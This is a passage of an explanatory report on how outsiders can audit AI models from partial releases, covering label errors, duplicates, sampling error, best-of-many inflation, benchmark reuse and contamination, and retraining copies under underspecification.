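X also began testing a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets some users download information about limits on their posts' visibility. Begeek complained in *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) that the tool mostly supplies combined statistics in a raw data file, which few people will want to read.

Musk hasn't kept his original promise. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell from the 2025 code which optional components were turned on, let alone what a user would probably see. They accept that X has legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since spammers could exploit exact safety thresholds. But outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission protects users or only X.

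### Four remedies

Bekavac and Mayer propose four changes, none of which requires X to publish the ranking model's learned weights.

X could publish documentation for Grok's labelling, including its prompts, its training objectives and its accuracy for each label. This would move the labels from Class III to Class II. An auditor could then see, for example, how X defines "spam" and how often Grok applies the label wrongly.

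X could also publish the live values of its settings, including those for different experiment groups. The August release included some of these values for the newer system. For the 2025 system, they would show which optional components were running and which kinds of engagement X rewarded.

The third proposal is to list the code each product uses and mark or remove old code. This is probably the easiest to justify, because it would reveal few secrets and would have prevented the confusion over the 36 parameters.

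X could update the public code whenever it changes the production system. Auditors could then date their findings and see when X removed a feature such as the checkmark multiplier. They would still need a way to confirm that the public version was the one in use.

Even with all four changes, Grok's decisions wouldn't be fully reproducible. X labels each post once and stores the result, but running the same model on the same post again may produce a different label. Auditors would therefore need the stored labels as well as the prompts.

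## Examining the validation set

Anyone with a copy of the validation set can examine it without running the model. They can find out where the examples came from, look for wrong labels and duplicates, count the examples in each group, and compare those counts with the makeup of the population the model will serve. Faults in the examples can make the published score too high or too low, even if the developer calculated it honestly.

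### Where the examples came from

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a dataset that researchers use to test software for sorting scanned pages into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Its 400,000 pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, date from roughly the 1950s to 2006, and all concern that industry. Knowing this gives a reader reason to doubt that a high score would carry over to other documents, such as an insurance company's post. On documents from other sources, models that look only at the image of a page lost as much as 28 percentage points of accuracy, while models that read the text lost only 3 or 4.

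Readers also need to know what the labels mean. RVL-CDIP was released without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could identify wrong labels. In the hospital's set, "high risk" could mean that a patient later needed intensive care or only that a doctor was worried, and a model might predict one well but not the other.

The developer should also say who chose the examples and what they left out. Someone who has seen the model's answers could quietly drop the hard cases. Keeping only hard cases lets wrong labels build up, a problem that *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines in image tests built from pictures that earlier models got wrong. If someone has labelled a photo of a wolf "husky", a model that answers "wolf" is marked wrong, so the photo stays in the test.

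Before publishing, the developer should search the examples for personal details. Larson and Leach found such details, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, on 15,956 pages of the RVL-CDIP dataset more than ten years after its release. They replaced the details with invented ones, and none of one model's predictions on 445 résumés changed.

### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in 10 well-known test sets. They trained models to predict the labels and flagged examples where a model's prediction strongly disagreed with the label. Paid workers then checked flagged examples, with five workers reviewing each one, and confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody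 checked the examples that the models didn't flag.

A later study of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, supports that suspicion. Researchers commonly use its validation set of 50,000 images as a test set because the official test labels are secret. Northcutt and his co-authors confirmed errors in about 6% of it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and put the figure at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

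| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels | Who measured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation set | Photographs | About 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned pages | About 10.5% | Larson and Leach |

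An average can hide a very uneven spread. In RVL-CDIP, 1.5% of the résumés had the wrong label, compared with 31.3% of the letters.

Correcting labels is slow. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and expected to settle the rules in advance, but new questions kept arising, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so they had to revise the rules and recheck finished images. Volkov and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with the annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer at least partly about half of the time. An auditor of a hybrid release could likewise use a current model to find doubtful labels for people to settle.

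A few wrong labels can make a high score misleading. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 labels are wrong. If the model answered correctly for all 50 of those patients, those answers were counted among its 80 failures, and its real accuracy is 97%, not 92%. If it repeated all 50 mistakes, its real accuracy is 87%. The best reported score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. If the test pages have the average rate of label errors, a model that classified every page correctly would score only about 89.5%, so the model with the best score must have reproduced most of the wrong labels.

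Wrong labels often affect models' rankings less than their scores. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, left the rankings unchanged, though they calculated that somewhat more errors would have changed them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample from a test called ImageNet-Hard, while the order of the models stayed similar. However, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that corrections substantially changed the ranking of systems that turn questions into database queries. Even stable rankings would be of little use in judging a hybrid release, which usually comes with only one model's score.

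### Duplicates and giveaways

Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A model can get such pages right by remembering them. A developer's published count of matching examples may miss some of the overlap, even if the count is careful. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic data can bring the answers into training even after a developer has removed the exact questions.

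Outsiders can still look for duplicates within the validation set. If the hospital's 1,000 records described 500 patients twice each, the set would hold about half as much evidence as it seemed to.

Related examples in the training and test sets cause a similar problem. In *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026) used an automated Google service to train a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays of young children. The service split 5,824 images at random into training, validation and test sets. The public dataset had no patient identifiers, so X-rays of the same child may have ended up in both the training and test sets. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's test accuracy of 98.6%.

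Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) planned for this problem in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system*, a study of software that grades prostate biopsies. They kept all of a patient's slides on the same side of the split and used slides without a patient identifier only for development.

A validation set can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the task. Lawyers' identification codes appear on 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach trained a model on features of the codes alone, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Auditors can run a similar test on a published validation set with a small model of their own. The test would show that a shortcut exists, but not that the hidden model uses it. In the prostate study, the obvious shortcut was the pen marks that pathologists draw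 around cancer, so the researchers hid the marks, washed and rescanned the slides, or excluded those slides.

RVL-CDIP contains only page images, so each developer has to choose software to extract the text. That choice alone changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, which is another reason to publish the preprocessed inputs.

### Whether the examples fit the model's users

A validation set with perfect labels can still be unrepresentative of the people a model will be used on. In *Deep learning performance on MRI prostate gland segmentation*, Thimansson, Baubeta and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial products that outline the prostate on scans. All 123 patients later had their prostates removed, and the researchers acknowledge that this isn't the usual mix of patients in a radiology department.

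The proportion of sick people matters too. In the pneumonia study, 98.8% of the test images that the model marked as pneumonia were labeled pneumonia, but so were 73% of all the test images. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays and only 100 show pneumonia. At the error rates in the study, the model would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 28 of the 900 others, so only about 78% of its warnings would be right.

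Readers can make this adjustment if the developer publishes separate results for sick and healthy patients. No adjustment can make up for a kind of patient missing from the set. If the hospital's set contains no children, nobody can use it to estimate how well the model scores children.

### The margin of error

Even a well-chosen set gives only an estimate, because a different sample of patients would have produced a slightly different score. If a model has accuracy p on n independent examples, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

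1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 95% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about ±1.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

| Examples | Margin at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points |
| 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points |

A set of 1,000 patients may therefore be large enough to give a reliable overall score but far too small to give one for a subgroup of 50. The simple formula is also unreliable for a group this small, since 95% plus 6 points is more than 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, avoids this problem. If the model is right about 48 of 50 patients, the interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%.

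The pneumonia study shows how group size affects the uncertainty of an accuracy estimate. Its model correctly classified 421 of 424 pneumonia images, with a 95% interval of 97.9% to 99.8%. It correctly classified 153 of 158 normal images, with an interval three times as wide, from 92.8% to 98.6%.

A model that makes no errors on 1,000 validation examples could still have a failure rate near 0.3%, which would mean about 300 failures among 100,000 patients. A model with a 0.3% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of getting all 1,000 examples right.

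Auditors who search many subgroups should expect some false alarms. If they calculate 95% intervals for 20 separate groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval will miss the true value. Mulliqi and colleagues reduced this problem by naming their subgroups in advance, including four age bands. An auditor who finds an unexpected weakness should check it on new examples if possible.

These margins account only for chance variation in which examples were sampled. They don't account for wrong labels, related examples, an unsuitable mix of patients, or the bias from choosing the highest of several scores.

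### Reporting the best of 20 models

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 95% and tests each on the same 1,000 examples. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points, above the true accuracy. A developer who reports only the best model will therefore typically announce about 96.3%.

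| Equally good models tried | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 5 | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 1.7 points |

The winning model's score is too high by almost the whole margin of error, even though the developer hasn't falsified anything and the model is as good as the others. Readers can't correct the score unless they know how many models the developer tried.

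Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between any two models' results were 0.75, the inflation would fall by half, to about 0.6 points.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much picking a model on the test set inflates its reported accuracy. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then compared picking the best one on a separate validation set with picking it on the test set. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. The inflation on CIFAR-10 was small partly because both methods picked the same version in almost half of the runs.

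The rankings of the eight model designs hardly changed, so Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they disclose it. That is reasonable for a contest in which everyone does it, but it helps less with a hybrid release, where readers want to know how accurate one model is. The team also chose settings at random, and notes that people who learn from each result could inflate scores more.

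A hybrid developer should state how many models it compared on the published set, and give the winner's score on a separate test set.

### What per-example outputs add

Readers can check the hospital's score of 920 out of 1,000 only if they have the model's answer for each patient. With those answers, they can also recalculate the score after correcting a label or removing a duplicate.

Readers can also use the answers to study groups that the developer didn't report on. If the hospital's set includes 200 patients over eighty, and they account for 60 of the 80 failures, the model is correct for 70% of them and 97.5% of everyone else.

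The pneumonia researchers' model misclassified eight of 582 test images, labelling five normal X-rays as pneumonia and missing three cases of pneumonia. The researchers didn't keep the model's prediction for each image and couldn't recover the predictions afterwards, so they couldn't find out whether the eight images had faint signs of disease, poor positioning or distracting marks. The X-rays are public, but nobody can tell from them which eight the model got wrong.

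This kind of gap is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that presented a compressed model as equivalent to the original. None had released the per-example outputs for the tasks in question, although these are usually only a few megabytes. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether two models with the same score fail on the same examples. If the hospital compressed its model and the score stayed at 92%, the new version could still be failing a different 80 patients.

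Full outputs also help developers catch their own mistakes. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, describes an error in how its authors interpreted their data. They could find it because they had released the prompts, raw outputs and analysis code together. The summary tables would not have shown the error, since every number in them was correct.

With answers from many models, researchers can examine the questions themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models. One test in the archive uses simple logic puzzles about which animals fear which others. The models' results fell into groups according to the animal in the correct answer, which suggests the scores partly reflected a habit of naming certain animals. A hybrid release supplies answers from only one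 model, but outsiders can run their own models on the same examples and add the results.

Some outputs are too sensitive to publish. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends that developers at least keep the answer and score for each example and record the exact model version. They can then let independent auditors examine the data under controlled access.

### How a set wears out through reuse

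The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that once a developer has learned something from a test set, it can never again be a test set in the strictest sense. It suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one for development.

In theory, the damage can be severe. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest gap between score and true accuracy grows roughly as √(log k/n). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, shows that if each model can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k. The gap can then grow as √(k/n), which for 100 models is almost five times √(log k/n).

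Experience has been much more reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models' ranking by accuracy stayed almost the same.

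Scores fell less for better and generally newer models. If overuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have suffered most, because their developers had had the most time to adapt to the old sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their result is a reason not to read too much into an absolute score, since two sets made by the same method can give results 11 points apart.

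*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Rankings on its public leaderboards closely matched those on hidden data, even with thousands of teams taking part. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models make such similar predictions that testing many models reveals less about the test set than theory allows.

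This reassurance may not extend to newer tests that report many scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four collections of language-model tests by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and learning from the feedback. When the feedback reported only new record overall scores, the attack produced a false winner, which ranked first on the reused examples but not on fresh ones, in 49% of trials on average. The rate rose to 95% when the feedback included separate task scores for every combination that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

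These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But a downloadable validation set gives developers even more detailed feedback, since they can check every answer as often as they like.

### When the examples enter training

Training on the examples themselves can do far more damage than tuning on scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly downloadable language models. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions and answers from the same test, including the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, in this way.

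The authors then marked every recited example as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The other three models lost 1.3 to 5.0 points. This adjustment penalizes a model for recited questions it might have solved anyway, and it misses questions the model learned from but can't recite. Still, contamination changed the ranking here, which tuning on test scores has seldom done.

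Outsiders could discover this only because they could run the models, which a hybrid release without query access doesn't allow.

A private set of fresh examples is the safest alternative for an outside tester. Thimansson and colleagues chose their own hospitals' scans partly because one of the two products had been trained on well-known public datasets. Both products matched an expert's outlines closely, scoring 0.90 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. The maker of the second product had reported 0.94 in its own tests. Different patients could explain that gap, so it doesn't prove the maker's figure was inflated.

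*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* addresses the objection that publishing examples and outputs makes contamination worse. It replies that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know what they are, and it suggests holding some examples back or delaying publication. Filtering helps only if developers want to avoid contamination, so a hybrid developer should probably hold some examples back as well.

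### Locking the model before opening the data

The prostate-biopsy study is a good model for the order of events. Mulliqi and colleagues use "tuning" and "validation" in much the same way as the FDA, so their validation data is for the final test. Their plan had four steps:

1. Publish the analysis plan, which they did on 7 July 2024.
2. Lock the model's design, which they did on 16 August 2024. They had to fix every setting by this point, including the cutoffs for a positive result.
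3. Unlock the validation data and evaluate the locked model, which they scheduled for 2025.
4. Repeat the evaluation on new groups of patients without changing the model.

Because the researchers wrote the plan first, they couldn't choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. Locking the model stopped them from adjusting it to the validation slides. Some of those slides came from laboratories and scanners that had also supplied development data, and others came from new ones, so readers will be able to see how much accuracy the model loses in an unfamiliar hospital.

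The plan also covers wrong labels. If the model classifies a slide as benign but the original label is cancer of grade 2 or higher, or the reverse, a pathologist will re-examine the slide without seeing either answer. This is a sensible way to find clerical mistakes, but rechecking only the model's apparent errors can raise its measured accuracy and never lower it. Also rechecking a random sample of its apparently correct answers would make the comparison fairer.

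Readers still have to trust that nobody looked at the validation data early, although a cryptographic commitment can show which weights the developer had on a given date. A hospital can reduce the need for trust by locking its model's 21 numbers and then testing the model on patients who arrive afterwards, since their records don't exist when it locks the numbers.

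## Retraining the model from its published description

An outsider who has a model's architecture but not its weights can train new weights and score the new model on the published validation set. This tests whether the architecture can reach the score the developer claims. It can't show which mistakes the developer's model makes, because two models with the same architecture and score can fail on different examples.

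### How to train a copy

Suppose a second hospital wants to check the claim that the risk model classifies 920 of 1,000 patients correctly. It could proceed in five steps:

1. Build the network from the published configuration and confirm that it has 21 parameters.
2. Collect its own labelled records, using the developer's definition of "high risk", and remove anyone who also appears in the validation set.
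3. Run the records through the published preprocessing.
4. Train several copies, each from a different random seed (a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights). Choose the training settings using some of its own records, not the validation set.
5. Score every copy on the 1,000 validation records and report all the scores, since the best one alone would be too flattering.

A laptop could train the hospital's network in seconds. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 needed about $50,000 of computing, and hardly anyone outside the industry could afford to retrain the largest commercial models. Retraining is cheaper when the developer fine-tuned public weights, because an outsider can start from the same ones. That wouldn't work for Waymo's EMMA, which started from Google's secret Gemini weights.

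### What a match or a mismatch means

If the copies score between 91% and 93%, the hospital's claim of 92% is plausible, because the design can reach that score with data like the outsider's. But the match doesn't prove that the hidden model scored 92%, since a dishonest developer could have guessed a believable number for a network of this kind.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. If the copies reach only 84%, the second hospital may have had too few records, used poorer ones, or chosen bad training settings. The developer may also have left out an important detail or published an inflated score.

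The outsider can test some of these explanations, for example by training on half of its records and then on all of them. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, more data might close the rest of the gap. If accuracy is 84% both times, a shortage of records becomes a less likely explanation, and the outsider has more reason to ask whether the developer's training data included validation patients. It still couldn't call the claim false, because it can't rule out every flaw in its own attempt.

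An outsider can also train a simpler model on the same records. If that model reaches 92% too, the published architecture accounts for little of the score.

### Why equally accurate models differ

A copy can't stand in for the hidden model because of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data.

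F is the set of all functions an architecture can compute, and F* is the subset that reaches nearly the best score on examples like those in the validation set. Training returns one member of F*, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed can decide which. A good published score suggests that the hidden model belongs to F*, and a copy with the same score probably does too. The scores don't show whether the two models are alike in any other way.

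Suppose fever raised the pulse so regularly in the hospital's patients that, after preprocessing, temperature and pulse had the same value in every training and validation record. The hospital's network could then return the temperature with one set of weights and the pulse with another, and both versions would give identical answers for all 1,000 validation patients. They would give different answers for a new patient who has a fever but takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. If this patient has a temperature value of 0.9 and a pulse value of 0.2, the first version returns 0.9 and the second returns 0.2.

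People often inherit certain DNA variants together, so a formula for predicting a trait can use one variant or its neighbour with little effect on accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such formulas for predicting eye pressure, all from the records of mostly British volunteers. The formulas did about equally well on other British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British ones. A formula's score in the British group was a poor guide to its score in the non-British group (the rank correlation was 0.135).

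Their simplest example is an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the difference but not β and D separately. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the rate is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, yet in the standard epidemic model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in one case and under 5% in the other.

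### Retraining one design 50 times

D'Amour and colleagues then tested how much this matters for neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning.

They scored the copies on ImageNet's validation images, on heavily distorted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

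| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones.

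Copies with equal scores still gave many conflicting answers, which some researchers call "predictive multiplicity". On average, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary images, or about 8,000 of the 50,000. They disagreed on about 51% of the ObjectNet images, though in many of those cases both answers must have been wrong. The BiT copies disagreed less, on about 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

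These figures also show that copies often get the same images wrong. Each ResNet-50 copy misclassified about 24.1% of the ordinary images. Even if exactly one copy had been right in every disagreement, each would have been wrong alone on only about 8% of the images, so both were wrong on at least 16%. At least two-thirds of one copy's errors were therefore on images that the other also got wrong. An outsider can use a copy's errors as a list of difficult examples, but another copy might get up to a third of them right, and the overlap could be smaller still if the copy and the hidden model learned from different data.

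### Same accuracy, different habits

Retrained copies of a model can be almost equally accurate yet differ in ways that matter to users. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version in 20 separate runs to identify which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. The researchers then measured how closely each model's choices correlated with the share of women in various professions, although the sentences contained enough information to identify the person without it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship with accuracy.

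Researchers found a similar problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions, using three kinds of network layer and five random seeds for each, and all had similar overall scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. All the versions did worse, some much more than others. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the decisions that changed were mostly at different moments in patients' records. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so neither the design nor the data had forced the models to rely on it.

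The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease model seemed to vary in accuracy between skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

They conclude that people should treat the results of such tests as "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures". A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, which a hybrid release withholds.

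### Two models with 50 errors each

Suppose two models share an architecture and each makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are on dialysis.

| Patients | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on dialysis | 3 (94% correct) | 20 (60% correct) |
| 950 others | 47 (95.1% correct) | 30 (96.8% correct) |
| All 1,000 | 50 (95% correct) | 50 (95% correct) |

Both models score 95% overall, but at least 34 patients, and possibly as many as 100, get a correct answer from one model and a wrong answer from the other.

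If the outsider's copy works well for dialysis patients but the hidden model doesn't, the outsider could wrongly report that the hidden model works well for them. If only the copy fails these patients, the outsider could accuse the developer of a serious failure that its model doesn't have. In both cases the outsider has measured the copy correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about the hidden model.

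Per-example outputs from the hidden model would prevent this mistake, because readers could count its errors on dialysis patients directly. But those outputs cover only the patients in the validation set. The network that relied on temperature and the one that relied on pulse gave the same answer for every validation patient, but different answers for the patient on beta blockers. Even a copy that matched the hidden model's answers on all 1,000 records could therefore give a different answer for a new kind of patient.

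Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors can attribute what they learn from queries to the system itself, while evidence from other kinds of access is "less conclusive". Evidence from a retrained copy is certainly less conclusive.

### What several copies can show

Training several copies is much more informative than training one. If 20 copies all do badly on dialysis patients, the design or the outsider's data probably contributes to the problem. If some copies make 3 errors on these patients and others make 20, the published score doesn't settle how well the hidden model does on them. In either case, the outsider can't predict the hidden model's result but has good reason to ask the developer to test it on these patients.

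Even if all the copies agree, the hidden model could still differ from them. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed explores a small part of F*.

The hidden training data may also contain a flaw that the outsider's data lacks. In a case D'Amour and colleagues cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, and a model learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Copies trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same shortcut. An outsider whose photographs had no ink marks could train any number of copies without finding the shortcut.

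### The dispute over Google's mammography model

In 2020, researchers at Google Health published a paper in *Nature* describing an AI system that detected breast cancer on mammograms and, in some settings, did better than radiologists. They didn't release the trained model or the training code. They said the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to be released, but their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

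Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three networks, called the lesion, breast and case models, and the critics listed the training settings they could find for each:

| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | Missing | Given | Missing |
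| Changes to the learning rate during training | Missing | Given | Missing |
| Optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) | Given | Given | Missing |
| Batch size (examples used in each step) | Given | Unclear | Given |
| Length of training | Missing | Given | Missing |

The description also left out the settings for the random changes the team made to images during training. These settings can considerably affect how well a model works. Haibe-Kains told The Batch (*Pushing for Reproducible Research*) that this was like listing a cake's ingredients without the amounts.

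The critics accepted that privacy rules might prevent Google from sharing patients' scans, but argued that this didn't excuse withholding the code. They suggested Google publish the code even if outsiders couldn't easily run it, with small artificial examples to show how it processed data. They also asked for the trained model, with technical protections for patients' privacy if necessary. If the scans had to stay private, Google could release the model's predictions and the correct labels, and let a few independent experts check the analysis on the original data. Without such steps, they wrote, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

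The Google researchers replied in *Nature*. According to The Batch, they said the missing training details were "of scant scientific value and limited utility to researchers outside our organization". They also said that keeping the model private was part of a sustainable business that would support future innovation, and that they had withheld one dataset to protect patients' privacy.

Google had a point that its training settings had limited value. The best learning rate for its scans might not be the best for another hospital's, and an outsider who used every setting exactly would still end up with a different model. But Google could have published the settings in a few lines. Without them, an outsider whose copy did badly couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the design or in their guesses about how to train it.

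The critics' most useful request was probably for the predictions and labels, which would have let readers check the published accuracy without retraining anything.

### How many radiology models outsiders can test

Google's secrecy was not unusual for medical AI. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 268 studies from 2022, published in five leading radiology journals, that had each developed a model to make predictions from medical images. Lee and colleagues checked whether another researcher could run each model on new patients.

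| Type of model | Studies | Models outsiders could run |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional regression | 120 | 88 (73.3%) |
| Deep learning (neural networks) | 113 | 13 (11.5%) |
| Other | 35 | 6 (17.1%) |
| All | 268 | 107 (39.9%) |

Regression models did well largely because their learned numbers often fit in a short table or formula, as the hospital's 21 would. For neural networks, Lee and colleagues usually required both the weights and the code to run the model. None of the 17 deep-learning studies that used X-rays or mammograms met the standard.

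Of the 107 models remaining in Lee and colleagues' count, 63 used open-source software for all their preprocessing.

One paper found training code for 25 of the 113 neural networks it examined, but it doesn't regard the code as a substitute for the weights. It argues that nobody can recreate the same model without the original data and settings, and that because of underspecification, even similar data can't guarantee the same performance. It also warns that the published training code may be incomplete.

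The study covers papers from 2022, so habits may have improved since. It also didn't count how many of those papers published their validation examples, so it can't show how common hybrid releases are in radiology.

### A pain-assessment model with secret weights

Bilous, Ostapchenko and colleagues (2026) came close to a hybrid release in *Decentralized Tele-Rehabilitation via Edge AI-Oracle Architecture for Spatiotemporal Pain Assessment*. Their software monitors people's faces during rehabilitation exercises at home and estimates whether they are in pain. The researchers withhold the code and trained weights as proprietary, but describe the architecture and training settings so that others can build their own version.

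Other researchers can obtain the data used to test the design. SynPAIN is a public collection of computer-generated faces, and BioVid contains recordings of volunteers as experimenters heated their skin. The training examples came from the same collections, so the release is more open than a hybrid release in one respect.

The software first locates 478 points on the face and calculates 42 distances between them for each video frame. Two LSTM layers, a kind of layer that processes a sequence step by step, then read the distances in order. An LSTM layer with n inputs and h units has 4 × (h × (h + n) + h) learned numbers, so a reader can check the stated size of the network:

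| Layer | Calculation | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First LSTM, 42 inputs and 64 units | 4 × (64 × 106 + 64) | 27,392 |
| Second LSTM, 64 inputs and 64 units | 4 × (64 × 128 + 64) | 33,024 |
| Ordinary layer, 64 inputs and 32 units | 64 × 32 + 32 | 2,080 |
| Output | 32 + 1 | 33 |
| Total | | 62,529 |

The total matches the published figure exactly. Bilous and colleagues measured the software's speed on a slightly smaller version of the model without the 32-unit layer. They give its size as 60,481, which is also correct.

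The main accuracy measure is the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of the model's "pain" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of actual pain cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On pairs of still images from SynPAIN, the LSTM design had an average F1 of 0.722. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for every part with 10 seeds, which made 50 models. Because the score is an average over these models, it describes the design and training method rather than any single set of withheld weights. Retraining is therefore an unusually good way to check it. An outsider could use the same five parts, which come with the dataset, and compare averages, but would learn much less about the weights in the finished product.

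### How closely a copy should match

The video results show how much variation an outsider should expect. On 40 SynPAIN clips, the LSTM design averaged 0.683 and a competing design scored 0.650. When Bilous and colleagues ran the same LSTM configuration again for another comparison, it averaged 0.723, which they attributed to run-to-run variation. That difference of 0.040 is larger than the LSTM's original lead of 0.033, so an outsider whose copy scored 0.65 would have no grounds for calling the claim false.

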